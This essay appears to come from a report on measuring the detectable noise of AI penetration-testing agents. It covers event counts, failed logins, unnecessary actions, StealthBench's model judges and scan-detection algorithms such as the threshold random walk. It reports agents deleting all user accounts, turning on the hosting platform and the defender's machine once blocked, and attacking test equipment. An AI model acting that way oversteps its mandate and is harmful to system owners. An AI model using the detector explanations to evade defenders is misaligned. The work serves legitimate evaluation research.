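Run A is twice as loud in total, four times as loud per action, equally loud per host and half as loud per milestone. Each of these comparisons is reasonable. The total measures how much evidence there is for a defender to find, and the hourly rate matters for rules that count failures within a few minutes.

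Events per action is the weakest basis for comparing models, because it depends so heavily on the harness. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same ten tasks in several harnesses. The model completed all ten for $8.58 in one harness, but only half of them for $49.34 in another. A harness that changes the cost nearly sixfold probably changes the number of actions too, though these figures don't measure actions directly.

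Time and host count are problematic denominators when evaluators compare different ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* fixed sessions at 60 minutes on one platform and set no time limit on two others. It measured success by captured flags on two platforms and by hosts the attacker fully controlled on the third. A single table of events per hour or per host across all three would mix different session limits and success measures.

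Events per milestone is the best of the five for comparing agents on one range, because it relates noise to progress. The evaluator has to fix the milestones before the first run, and some will be harder than others. In Irregular's worked example of SOLVE+, moving to a second host scores 3.4 for difficulty and collecting data there scores 0.8. The ratio is undefined for a run that reaches no milestones.

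### Agents that stop early and agents that get stuck

An agent that gives up early looks quiet because it makes few tool calls. In Kassianik and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and averaged 0.0 tool calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and averaged 1.4. These low averages are not evidence of stealth. After the evaluators' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol's success rate on the same challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although other conditions may have changed between the runs.

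Dividing by successes does not remove the problem. Sol's cost per solved challenge before verification was $0.42, the lowest in the comparison, even though Kassianik and colleagues included the cost of failed attempts. Sol spent almost nothing on the challenges it refused, and it solved a few of the others. Events per milestone could also be misleadingly low for an agent that reaches a single easy milestone after 300 events and then stops.

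An agent that is stuck tends to look noisy. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, ran an agent on 104 web hacking challenges and found a correlation of −0.661 between success and the number of tool calls. The median cost was $0.073 for a solved challenge and $0.357 for a failed one. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of this, since harder challenges take more work and the agent is more likely to fail them. Forgetting may also contribute. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, notes that one agent loses information when it summarises its progress, which may lead it to repeat operations.

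Limits on run length can hide both problems. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), most models averaged between 40 and 60 actions per run, probably because of the limit on interactions. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) capped runs at 50 iterations. David and Gervais suggest stopping an attempt at around 40 tool calls. That is a reasonable way to save money, but it would also make failed runs quieter without changing how the agent attacks.

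Reporting only successful runs is easy to explain, but it discards the failed runs, which may be the loudest, and favours agents that succeed only on easy tasks. In Dawson and Wood's results, Trinity Large had the best average stealth score on solved runs, 0.843 out of 1, but it solved only 47 of 115 runs. It tied for last place on the share of all valid runs that were both solved and stealthy, with 34.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on that measure with 53.8%, although its stealth score on solved runs was only 0.656.

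Truncating every run at a common milestone makes the comparison fairer. Suppose run A reaches its second milestone after 3,900 events and run B after 3,400. They were about equally noisy up to that point, which is not apparent from either the totals or the events per milestone. But truncation discards all later events, including the 2,250 that run B causes without reaching a third milestone. It also gives no result for runs that never reach the chosen milestone.

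The best main result is a plot of cumulative events against milestones reached, with one line per run. Run A's line climbs from 3,900 events at the second milestone to 11,300 at the eighth. Run B's line goes straight up from 3,400 to 5,650 at the second milestone, which shows where the agent got stuck. A mark at the end of each line should show whether the agent finished, gave up, refused or hit a limit. Crashes of the range or harness should be listed separately, because they are not results about the agent.

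The plot also gives the median number of events needed to reach a given milestone, a summary that includes failed runs. Suppose six of ten runs reach the third milestone, after 2,200, 2,400, 2,600, 2,900, 3,300 and 7,000 events. The median of these six is 2,750. If the other four runs count as needing more events than any of the six, the median of all ten is halfway between 3,300 and 7,000, at 5,150. An agent that quits after 300 events no longer lowers the figure. If fewer than half the runs reach the milestone, the result is "not reached".

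Kassianik and colleagues apply a similar idea to tool calls, using finished runs to plot the share of attempts that succeed within each number of calls. Most models stop gaining at around 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash keeps solving more challenges beyond 800. An evaluator with labelled telemetry could draw the same curve using events instead of calls.

### Medians, intervals and log scales

Event counts are usually skewed because they cannot fall below zero, but one broad scan or loop can add tens of thousands of events. Suppose five runs of the same agent cause 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 82,000 events. The mean is 20,000, which is more than three times the count in any of the first four runs, while the median is 5,000. On a linear axis, the 82,000-event run would squeeze the others together at the bottom. A log scale gives every doubling the same distance, so the difference between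 3,000 and 6,000 stays visible. Zero has no logarithm, so runs without events need a separate mark.

The median shouldn't replace the individual points, because the run with 82,000 events may be the one a defender would catch. It also needs an interval. If the runs are independent, the range from the smallest to the largest of *n* counts contains the agent's true median with a probability of at least

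1 − 2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For five runs this is about 94%, but here the interval is wide, from 3,000 to 82,000. For three runs, a common number in agent evaluations, it is only 75%. Runs A and B are single runs, so they cannot show that one agent is noisier than another.

With more runs, an evaluator can bootstrap the median by repeatedly resampling the existing results and recalculating it. The evaluator should resample whole runs, not individual events, because a single decision to scan may produce thousands of events. Kassianik and colleagues resample whole challenges, keeping the three attempts at each together, for much the same reason.

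### When one event matters more than ten thousand

A count gives every event the same weight. Ten thousand requests to an internal web page may look like ordinary use, while one program creating a thread inside another can be a sign of code injection. Microsoft describes Sysmon's record of these thread-creation events as low in volume and high in signal, but it also warns that rare events are not necessarily malicious and common ones are not necessarily safe. Judging whether an event is rare requires a comparison with the baseline, which an anomaly score provides.

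Events also differ in how much they reveal about the attacker. A visit to a landing page and a registration form filled in with an invented identity could each count as a single web request, but Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that the visit gives away much less. They try to identify the model behind an attack from what the target can observe, so their decoy services require written text, such as a change record, before releasing credentials. With that text and any model name the agent declares, they pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

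## Failed attempts and unnecessary actions

Defenders can usually learn more from a failed login than from a successful one, because an attacker with a valid password can look like the account's owner, while every wrong guess leaves a record. The noise profile therefore needs to measure failures separately. Unnecessary actions are harder to measure because they often succeed and leave the same records as useful ones.

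### Failures that leave a record

Five common failures leave traces on the target, but ordinary use of a network produces similar records.

| Failure | Record that shows it | Innocent events that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected login | Failed login in the authentication log | A mistyped password, or a service still using an old one |
| Denied file access | File-access audit record marked as failed | An employee opening a folder they have no rights to |
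| Command that exits with an error | Process-exit record with an error code | A script checking whether a file exists |
| Web request answered with an error | Web server log entry with a status code from 400 to 599 | A dead link or an expired session |
| Exploit that crashes a service | Crash report, or a record that the service stopped unexpectedly | A software bug or a lack of memory |

Unanswered connections are failures too, but they mostly come from scanning and fit better with the measures of scan breadth.

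Innocent failures are common. Bohuk, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *The Sticky Problem of Measuring Passwords*, monitored logins at two large universities and found that 30% of the failed requests at one of them were typos of the real password. Labelling should keep such failures out of the attacker's count, but the range still needs some, because if its simulated users never mistype a password, an attacker's wrong guess will look much more unusual than it would in a real company.

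Sysmon records that a process ended but not its exit code, so counting failed commands on Windows requires enabling the system's own process-exit logging. A nonzero exit code doesn't always mean failure, however. The Linux search tool grep exits with code 1 when it finds no match.

One action can also cause many failures that aren't the attacker's own attempts. If an exploit takes down a web server, every employee who tries to use it may get an error. If the attacker resets the password of an account used by a service that retries its login once a minute, that one successful action leads to 360 failed logins in six hours. The attacker caused these events, so they belong in the event count, but the evaluator should list them separately from failed attempts.

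Many of an agent's mistakes never reach the target. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) read 360 runs by hand. In these runs, three penetration-testing systems using GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1 attacked 20 known vulnerabilities. Of the 291 failed runs, 56.4% included a wrong assumption about which commands, libraries or other resources were available. In one, the agent tried to process the target's reply with a program that wasn't installed. The error occurred on the agent's side, so the target's sensors had no failure to record.

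The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a command execution error rate, which researchers have used to study how often an agent generates invalid commands. An agent with a high error rate could still cause few failures on the target.

Telemetry can also miss failures that do reach the target. In another run that Yu and colleagues read, the agent sent malformed exploit requests to a Confluence server and got back nothing or a redirect to the login page. A redirect isn't an error code, so a count of web errors would leave it out. An error code also doesn't prove that an exploit failed, since the malicious code may run before the server returns the error.

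A single web request can contain many attempts. One task in *StealthBench*, the benchmark by Dawson and Wood, has a service that accepts a batch of guesses at a one-time code. The web server may log hundreds of guesses as one entry, so an evaluator needs the application's own log to count them.

### Four measures of failed logins

Logins are the easiest failures to measure, because each record usually gives the outcome and the account. Suppose a run has *N* login attempts, of which *F* fail. There are four useful measures:

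- The failure count is *F*.
- The failure ratio is *F*/*N*.
- The longest streak is the largest number of consecutive failures with no success between them.
- The number of distinct accounts tried is the number of different account names in the attempts.

The failure count grows with the length of the run and with automatic retries. For example, a program that submits each password three times produces three failures for each wrong guess.

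The ratio of failed logins to all login attempts is unreliable when there are few attempts, since a run whose only attempt fails scores 100%. It also depends on what the agent does after it gets in. An agent that opens a new session for every command adds hundreds of successful logins, so its ratio is lower than that of an agent that guessed just as many wrong passwords but reused one session.

The longest streak of failures depends on the order of the attempts, because one success in the middle cuts it short. It also depends on whether the target limits the rate of logins. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* examined about 18,000 sites and found that only around 25–30% did. Where there is a limit, a short streak may mean that the target stopped accepting attempts.

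Attacks with the same number of failed logins can differ in how many accounts they target. *Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 34 million login requests from the same two universities and found 29 clusters of attacks. Many were high-volume attacks that tried about one password per account. Another campaign tried an average of 25 passwords on each of 127 users, or about 3,200 guesses in total. At one guess per account, that many guesses would reach about 3,200 accounts. But an agent that invents usernames raises the number of accounts without touching any real ones, so nonexistent usernames should be counted separately.

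The universities had no labels for attack traffic, so Islam and colleagues grouped requests by source address and day to find patterns. An evaluator with a labelled run can calculate the measures for the whole run and for each account or source.

### Comparing the failures in runs A and B

In run A, 880 of the 900 logins fail. In run B, 30 of the 60 fail.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
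| Failure count | 880 | 30 |
| Failure ratio | 98% | 50% |
| Longest possible streak | 880 | 30 |
| Shortest possible value of the longest streak | 42 | 1 |
| Failures per milestone | 110 | 15 |

Run A has about 29 times as many failures but only about twice the failure ratio. It would score the same on ratio alone as a run with only 49 failures in 50 logins, and the same on count alone as a run with 880 failures in 88,000 logins, where only 1% fail. Reporting both numbers distinguishes run A from both of these runs.

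Run A's 20 successes can divide its 880 failures into at most 21 groups. Since 880/21 is 41.9, some group must contain at least 42 failures in a row. Run B's 30 successes could separate all 30 of its failures, and even if they didn't, its longest streak couldn't exceed 30, so Run A has the longer streak whatever the order.

That holds for the run as a whole, but not necessarily for each account. Suppose run A makes four wrong guesses at each of 220 accounts, while run B makes all 30 of its wrong guesses at one account, with no success between them. The longest streak of failures on any account is then 4 in run A and 30 in run B. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, point out that lockout rules can work well against repeated guesses at one account but help little when the guesses are spread widely. A count of lockouts could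 therefore rank run B as noisier, even though run A has far more failures.

Counting failures also changes which run looks noisier per milestone. Run A has half as many events per milestone as run B, but about seven times as many failed logins.

### Deciding whether an action was needed

Suppose an agent lists a folder on a file server and lists it again half an hour later. The second listing was unnecessary if the agent still had the first result, but sensible if it was checking for new files. The telemetry looks the same either way because it doesn't record what the agent knew, so someone has to read the action log to judge whether the second listing was necessary.

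The judge also needs a definition of "unnecessary". Counting every action the agent could have left out without missing a milestone would penalise reasonable exploration. If a password is on one of five servers and the agent finds it in the fourth one it searches, the first three searches were unnecessary only in hindsight.

The alternative is to ask whether the action had a reasonable chance of helping, given what the agent knew at the time. This compares agents more fairly but leaves more room for disagreement. The judge should see only the part of the log before the action, because knowing how the run ended makes failed attempts look less reasonable than they were.

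Forgetting is a common cause of unnecessary actions. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analysed 200 failed runs, which two researchers coded independently. In some runs, the agent found credentials early but lost track of them before it needed them. It then either searched for them again or failed to log in. Forgetting can therefore cause successful but redundant actions in one run and failed logins in another, and a count of failures would include only the failed logins.

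A script can find some unnecessary actions without a judge by counting the events after an agent reaches its objective, when it needs to do little except report the result. Dawson and Wood describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the flag by creating a new project, then modified an existing project anyway.

The evaluator can also count requests sent after a service has returned a rate-limit error. Some of these may be sensible retries after a pause, so the result should include the time between requests.

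### Repetition and dead ends in runs read by hand

Yu and colleagues found repeated mistakes in 66.7% of failed runs, or about 194 of 291. They counted a mistake as repeated when the agent tried something again after the same run had shown it didn't work. In one run, the agent repeated a failed edit to a script despite an instruction from the environment not to. This repetition would leave nothing in the target's telemetry, because the script was in the agent's own workspace.

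Two of the researchers labelled 60 failed runs independently as a test. They agreed on whether there was a repeated mistake in 88% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.70, which is reasonable reliability for a judgment of this kind and implies that chance alone would give agreement of about 60%. However, the label applies to the whole run, so a run with one repeated mistake counts the same as a run with fifty.

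The results also depend on the harness. In the PentestAgent system, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 reduced the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes from 75.9% to 39.0%. In PentestGPT, where a human carries out the commands that the model suggests, the same change raised the share from 51.8% to 82.2%. GPT-5.1 succeeded more often in both systems, so its failed runs cover a different mix of tasks than GPT-4.1's. Even so, the opposite changes in the two systems are a reason not to attribute repetition to the model alone.

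In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar describes a 2026 audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery in which newer models attacked 54 usable web targets without source code or hints. Four open-weight models reached 52 of the targets between them, while Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, reached 48. Koyalwar doesn't treat this difference as meaningful, because changing the harness alone moved the results by more than four targets.

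Koyalwar also checked 54 failed runs against the raw event logs. Only one was a genuine failure to find the vulnerability. In 46, the model attacked the right vulnerability but couldn't complete the attack. Much of the activity in these runs may therefore have been failed attempts to exploit a real vulnerability, which are hard to call unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues found a different pattern from Koyalwar's audit. In 39.2% of their failed runs, the main obstacle was confirming the right page, service or other point of attack, even though the agent had been told which vulnerability to use. The audit's newer models may explain the difference, but the targets and definitions of failure also differed.

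In Koyalwar's audit, one model read the correct hostname in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong host. Another model named the right vulnerability and technique three times over 40 turns but did something else each time. The repeated requests should be easy to find in network records if the sensors cover that host. The mismatch between what the second model named and what it did is visible only in the action log.

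Koyalwar's written account of the audit gives no request volumes, so it doesn't show how much traffic the models caused. Most successful runs began with a guess at the exact vulnerability to test, which was cheaper and faster than exploring the target systematically. Guessing probably took fewer requests too, but cost is a poor measure of request volume. The cheapest model ran all 54 targets for well under a dollar, while the most expensive open-weight model cost $36.64, and token prices could account for much of that gap.

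The audit is more useful for showing the limits of reference solutions. Half of all successful runs departed from the intended path, and 27% used a different exploit. An evaluator who counted every action off that path as unnecessary would penalise agents for finding another route, even if it was shorter.

Some models also attacked the test equipment, apparently because they mistook it for part of the challenge. Those events should be counted separately, since a real network would not contain this equipment.

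Another difficulty in Koyalwar was that the open-weight models produced their full reasoning, while the closed models gave only a summary that left out most of what the audit needed. This affects any judgment of whether an action was necessary, because a reader may be able to tell that one model had a reason for a strange request but be unable to check this for another. For a fair comparison, the judge should see only the actions and outputs of both.

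### StealthBench

Reading every run by hand is slow, so Dawson and Wood gave the job to a panel of three AI models. They built StealthBench from 11 incidents in real security testing, which they sorted into six dimensions:

- credential handling, such as putting a stolen key in an uploaded file;
- destructive operations, such as deleting real accounts to prove a point;
- detection cascade, such as scanning on after the target has started to block requests;
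- telemetry injection, such as leaving a scanner's name in the target's logs;
- artifact contamination, such as mixing internal notes into a report;
- noise discipline, such as repeating requests or testing something already confirmed.

Of these dimensions, noise discipline is the closest to unnecessary actions. Detection cascade is also closely related to noise, but a run can fail some of the other dimensions with a single request.

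Each of StealthBench's 14 tasks is a small web application that the agent can exploit cleanly or recklessly. The prompt asks the agent to find a vulnerability and recover a flag, and doesn't mention stealth. A run fails if at least two of the three judges find a stealth failure under the task's rubric. Runs don't receive a separate verdict on each of the six dimensions, so StealthBench can't provide a noise profile.

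Dawson and Wood tested eight models and collected 771 usable runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved cleanly | 338 | 43.8% |
| Solved with a stealth failure | 189 | 24.5% |
| Not solved | 244 | 31.6% |

More than a third of all the successful runs had a stealth failure.

Runs with fewer steps don't necessarily get better results. In one task, the agent has to show that an ordinary analyst account can change user records. Trinity Large took 32 steps and created one disposable user, which all three judges accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol took 16 steps, but it made every existing user an administrator and then deleted all five. The judges rightly failed it, although it would rank as the quieter run by number of steps.

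The share of clean solutions varied more by task than by model. It ranged from 0% on four tasks to 100% on another, but only from 34.8% to 53.8% across models, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. Uneven numbers of runs per task can therefore skew a model's overall share. Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the seven tasks it solved cleanly at least once, but only five to nine on each of the others.

Dawson and Wood argue that different run counts don't bias the comparison because each model's rate uses its own total, but that would be true only if each model had the same mix of tasks. Giving all 14 tasks equal weight lowers Opus 4.8's rate from 53.8% to 45.0%, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had five runs on every task, stays at 40.0%. Opus still comes first, but its lead over Nemotron shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 5.

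### How far to trust the model judges

Any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on 90% to 94% of runs, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.87. Agreement was high, but some cases were probably easy, since every solution to one task was clean and every solution to another had a stealth failure.

Agreement on noise discipline is less certain. Dawson and Wood say the judges diverge on it but give no separate agreement figure. The split verdicts typically involved actions that could be seen as either reconnaissance or noise, such as trying a series of web addresses at a moderate rate. The overall agreement therefore isn't evidence that the judges are reliable about unnecessary requests.

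Human experts have not checked the verdicts either. This matters because accuracy can vary widely between judges and between types of question. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to judge three runs of an attack agent on a small Windows network and compared the answers with those of human experts. They scored the judges by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall (the share of true cases that the judge finds). The best judge overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83 across all questions but only 0.50 on questions about operational security. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on those questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.07.

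One of the questions, on unnecessary noise, was whether the agent had avoided repeating scans for data it already had. Claude Sonnet 4 marked a run as failing this question because the agent hadn't scanned enough, which was almost the opposite of what the question meant. Caldwell and colleagues found that more specific wording fixed this kind of mistake.

Each judge also repeated its work five times and gave mostly consistent answers, so a majority vote over repeated judgments would probably not fix many errors. The evidence is limited, since there were only three runs, GPT-4.1 was both the attacker and one of the judges, and all these models are now old. Current models are probably better judges, but their accuracy on noise still needs to be checked directly against human judgments.

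Another problem with StealthBench is that its three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were also among the eight models tested. They showed no obvious sign of favouring themselves, since Sol tied for last place and the judges weren't told which model had produced each run. The greater risk is that similar models share blind spots and all accept the same poor behaviour. Judges from outside the test would reduce this risk, but probably not remove it.

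The harness may also have caused some of the bad behaviour. It stopped every command after 30 seconds, but some services required a 60-second pause after too many requests, so an agent that tried to wait in a single command would have been cut off. Dawson and Wood note that the clean solutions don't require waiting, but the limit made it awkward for an agent on the wrong path to back off properly. No run on the task about backing off was both solved and clean, but given the time limit, that result is poor evidence that the models lack restraint.

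The last weakness is that the judges read only transcripts, where a one-line loop may be the only sign of a thousand requests. StealthBench's targets are web applications, so it would have been easy to include a request log from each.

### Turning judgments into event counts

Combining human reviewers' judgments with labelled telemetry shows how much noise the unnecessary actions caused. Suppose reviewers mark 113 of run A's 565 actions as unnecessary, and tracing links those 113 actions to 6,780 of the run's 11,300 events. In run B, they mark 452 of 1,130 actions as unnecessary, and tracing links those 452 to 1,695 of 5,650 events.

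In run A, 20% of the actions were unnecessary, but they caused 60% of the events, perhaps because the run repeated a broad scan. In run B, 40% of the actions were unnecessary, but they caused only 30% of the events. A judge working from transcripts alone would conclude that run B was more wasteful, although run A's unnecessary actions caused four times as many events as run B's.

If a model does the judging, its errors need correcting. Let *p* be the true share of actions that were unnecessary, *s* the share of those that the judge flags, and *f* the share of necessary actions that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all actions, so

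*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Human reviewers can estimate *s*, the share of unnecessary actions that the judge flags, and *f*, the share of necessary actions that it flags by mistake, by checking a random sample of actions that includes some the judge did not flag. If *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.1 and the judge flags 24% of the actions, then 20% of the actions were unnecessary, and a third of the flagged actions were necessary.

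The problem is worse when unnecessary actions are rare. If they make up only 5% of all actions, the same judge flags 13.5% of actions, and about 70% of its flags are wrong. The correction adjusts the estimated share of unnecessary actions but can't identify which flags are wrong, so reviewers still have to check the flagged actions that caused the most events. They should also estimate *s* and *f* separately for each agent, because a judge that misses more unnecessary actions in long logs would make an agent with long logs look more disciplined than it is.

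## How widely the attacker scans

An agent on an unfamiliar network has to find out which machines are there. It can do this by scanning, which means contacting many addresses or ports to see which respond. A port is a numbered entry point on a machine where a service can listen, such as 443 for encrypted web pages. A sweep tries the same port on many addresses, while a port scan tries many ports on one machine. Sweeps stand out because they contact many addresses with no machine behind them, which ordinary users rarely do.

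### Six measures of breadth

- **Distinct hosts contacted:** the number of different addresses the attacker tried, including those where nothing answered.
- **Distinct ports per host:** the number of different ports it tried on each machine.
- **Distinct host-port pairs:** the number of different combinations of address and port.
- **Share of the address space touched:** distinct addresses tried, divided by all the addresses in the range.
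- **New destinations per minute:** how quickly it tried addresses it had not tried before.
- **Share of first contacts with no answer:** how often the first attempt to reach an address met silence.

Suppose the 20 hosts in the invented range share a block of 254 usable addresses, and the attacker connects from outside it. Run A tries a web port on all 254 addresses, then 99 more ports on each of the 20 hosts that answer. Run B tries 12 addresses, gets answers from 8 and scans 250 ports on each of those.

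| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distinct hosts contacted | 254 | 12 |
| Ports per host that answered | 100 | 250 |
| Host-port pairs | 2,234 | 2,004 |
| Share of the address space touched | 100% | 5% |
| New destinations in the busiest minute | 254 | 3 |
| First contacts with no answer | 92% | 33% |

The two runs have similar numbers of host-port pairs, although run A scanned widely and run B concentrated on a few machines.

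Repeating a scan raises the event count but none of the distinct counts. If run A does its whole scan three times, it makes 6,702 connections but still covers only 2,234 pairs. An agent that forgets its earlier findings may repeat scans, as the one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did in sessions of more than eight hours.

How much of a scan is recorded also depends on where the sensor is. *LLM* (2026), a paper on defending networks by changing their hosts' addresses, considers attackers who search with ARP requests, which are used to find the machine that holds a given address on the local network. These requests don't cross a router, so flow records collected at the router miss the whole sweep.

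### The threshold random walk

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, developed an algorithm called the threshold random walk to catch scanners after only a few connections. It relies on the fact that scanners don't know where the servers are and so fail more often than ordinary users. For each source address, it works like this:

1. Start a likelihood ratio at 1.
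2. When the source opens a connection, check whether it has tried that destination address before. If it has, ignore the connection.
3. Otherwise, record a success if the destination accepts the connection and a failure if it refuses or stays silent.
4. Multiply the ratio by the probability of that outcome for a scanner, divided by its probability for an ordinary host.
5. Call the source a scanner if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, or benign if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, wait for the next connection.

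Suppose ordinary hosts succeed on 80% of first contacts and scanners on 20%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. To catch 99% of scanners while flagging 1% of ordinary hosts, Jung and colleagues set the upper threshold at 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three straight failures give a ratio of 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, which triggers an alarm. In traffic to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the algorithm flagged scanners after about four addresses on average, whereas the laboratory's existing rule required 20.

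An evaluator who has labelled the attacker's events doesn't need an alarm, so they can drop step 5 and keep the ratio as a score. After *u* failures and *v* successes, the ratio is

4<sup>*u*</sup> × 0.25<sup>*v*</sup> = 4<sup>*u* − *v*</sup>.

The exponent is easier to report than the ratio. If every live host accepts the first connection, the exponent is 234 − 20 = 214 for run A and 4 − 8 = −4 for run B. Run B tried 250 ports on each of eight machines, but it looks like an ordinary user because the algorithm counts only the first contact with each address. A report should therefore give the number of ports tried per host alongside the score.

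Run A's ratio is about 10<sup>129</sup>, but these aren't real odds, because the calculation treats each outcome as independent and neighbouring addresses are often empty together. The 80% success rate is also an assumption. Jung and colleagues found that almost no benign users hit an inactive server, but they chose a lower success rate to avoid flagging web crawlers and proxies. An evaluator can estimate the rate for a range from its control runs.

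Their accuracy figures also need some caution. They had few confirmed scanners, so they classed many other hosts as suspects by the share of local addresses those hosts had failed to reach. The algorithm itself uses a very similar measure, and they call their argument "nearly circular". The problem is smaller on a range where the evaluator knows which machine is the attacker.

### Empty addresses and prior knowledge

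Run A's sweep makes 234 unanswered contacts because 234 addresses are empty. If the evaluator gives the same agent a list of the 20 hosts, the agent has no reason to try the empty addresses, and almost every first contact succeeds. The exponent drops from 214 to −20, although the agent is no better at staying quiet.

Changing the size of the address block has a similar effect. Suppose the same 20 hosts are in a block of 30 usable addresses and the agent again tries every address. Only 10 contacts fail, so the exponent is −10. The agent sweeps the whole network in both cases, but its score indicates scanning only in the first.

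The evaluator can partly correct for this by replacing the scanner's assumed 20% success rate with the share of addresses that are live. In the small block that share is two-thirds, so a failure multiplies the ratio by 1.67 and a success by 0.83. The full sweep then gives a ratio of about 4, which is weak evidence of scanning. A weak result is reasonable here because outcomes alone can't distinguish a scanner from an ordinary user when most addresses answer.

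Real networks differ at least as much. About 4.4% of addresses were active at Lawrence Berkeley, compared with 42% at the other site Jung and colleagues studied. By their formula, raising a scanner's success rate from 20% to 40% increases the average number of contacts needed to catch it from 5.4 to 11.8.

If the agent doesn't try every address, the number of failed probes depends on how the live hosts are arranged. *LLM* describes attackers who probe in sequence, at random, or near the last host they found. An agent that searches nearby addresses will have few failures if all 20 hosts are next to each other, and many more if they are spread across the block.

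Hosts may also come and go. Alsaleh and van Oorschot examine this problem for this kind of detector in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. If a server on the range crashes before the agent first tries it, a contact that should have succeeded fails. The evaluator therefore needs a record of which hosts were running at the time, as well as a list of those the range is supposed to contain.

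A report of scan breadth should include the information the agent received at the start. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the agent attacked two labs from the training company Hack The Box, starting with a whole subnet in one and a single address in the other. An agent that scanned the same way in both would probably contact more addresses in the first.

### Breadth beyond what the task required

Absolute breadth measures how much scanning a defender could have seen. To judge whether the agent scanned more than it needed to, the evaluator has to subtract the minimum breadth the task requires, which should be fixed before the first run.

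The simplest minimum assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge. The evaluator lists every known route to each milestone and counts the hosts and host-port pairs that an agent would have to contact on the shortest one. If a successful run later finds a shorter route, the evaluator should lower the minimum for every run. Suppose run A's eight milestones require contact with six hosts, and run B's two milestones require contact with two. Run A contacted 254 hosts, so its excess is 248, and run B contacted 12, so its excess is 10.

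That is a harsh standard for an agent that starts with only an address block. A fairer comparison is with a blind search that tries addresses in random order and stops once it has found every host it needs. For *k* required hosts among *n* addresses, this takes an average of

*k*(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1)

contacts. For run A, with six required hosts among 254 addresses, the average is about 219. Most of its apparent excess therefore comes from not knowing where the hosts were, and it contacted only 35 more addresses than a blind search would. For run B the average is 170, far more than the 12 addresses it tried, so it was either very lucky or had another source of information. Reporting both comparisons separates the cost of missing information from the cost of careless scanning.

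Ports need the same treatment, because a narrow scan can miss a service the attacker needs. In a 30-host scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the way into the database subnet was a service on port 4444. The agent never found it and missed ten of the 30 flags. If the minimum had included only common ports, a scan that found this service would have looked excessive.

Contacts outside the permitted network should be counted separately. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent was blocked, it turned to the platform hosting the range, the management network and the defender's own machine. They had to forbid these targets in its prompt.

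### Where the counts go wrong

Several machines can share one address through network address translation, and a proxy makes connections on behalf of other machines. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker against AI defenders on two ranges. In one experiment, the agent used a remote-desktop service as a proxy and mapped about 40 hosts through it. Flow records beyond the proxy would list the proxy as the source, while records on the attacker's side would show connections only to the proxy. To count all the hosts the agent scanned, the evaluator has to match the proxy's outgoing connections to the agent's action log.

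An attacker can also spread a scan over many source addresses. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) studies Crackonosh, malware whose infected machines each scan slowly, and measures the ratio of source addresses to destination addresses. The ratio is low for most scanners, which cover whole blocks from a single address, and high for Crackonosh. On a range, the evaluator should combine the contacts from every host the agent controls before counting distinct destinations. Otherwise, five compromised hosts that each try the same 20 addresses would seem to have contacted 100.

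Legitimate tools also scan. Of the 33 hosts that Jung and colleagues' algorithm wrongly flagged at Lawrence Berkeley, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. Companies often run vulnerability scanners on their networks, and an AI defender may scan them too. Balassone and colleagues gave their defender 30 minutes before each attack, and it spent part of that time surveying the hosts. The control run should therefore include the monitoring tools and the defender.

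Time windows cause a different error. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) uses the rate of connections to new destinations to detect fast-spreading worms. Rate measures bursts well, but a sweep of 254 addresses spread evenly over six hours averages only 0.7 new destinations a minute. Adding up hourly counts of distinct destinations overstates the scan's breadth, since an agent that contacts the same 20 hosts every hour would score 120 after six hours. The evaluator should count distinct destinations over the whole run and report the busiest minute separately.

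An agent can discover hosts with almost no scanning. A company's directory service holds a list of its computers, so one query can reveal all 20 hosts, while the flow records show only a connection to a server that every employee's machine also uses. The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found internal machines through name-server queries, routing tables and firewall rules as well as scans. The action log shows how many hosts the agent learned about, and that number is worth reporting alongside the number it contacted.

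### Evidence on AI agents

Evaluations of AI agents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe scanning in words, and there appears to be no set of measurements for comparing how widely different agents scan. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their agent to be stealthy but found it noisy in practice, partly because of its port scans. Their evidence is counts of alerts and login attempts, which don't show how many hosts or ports the agent tried.

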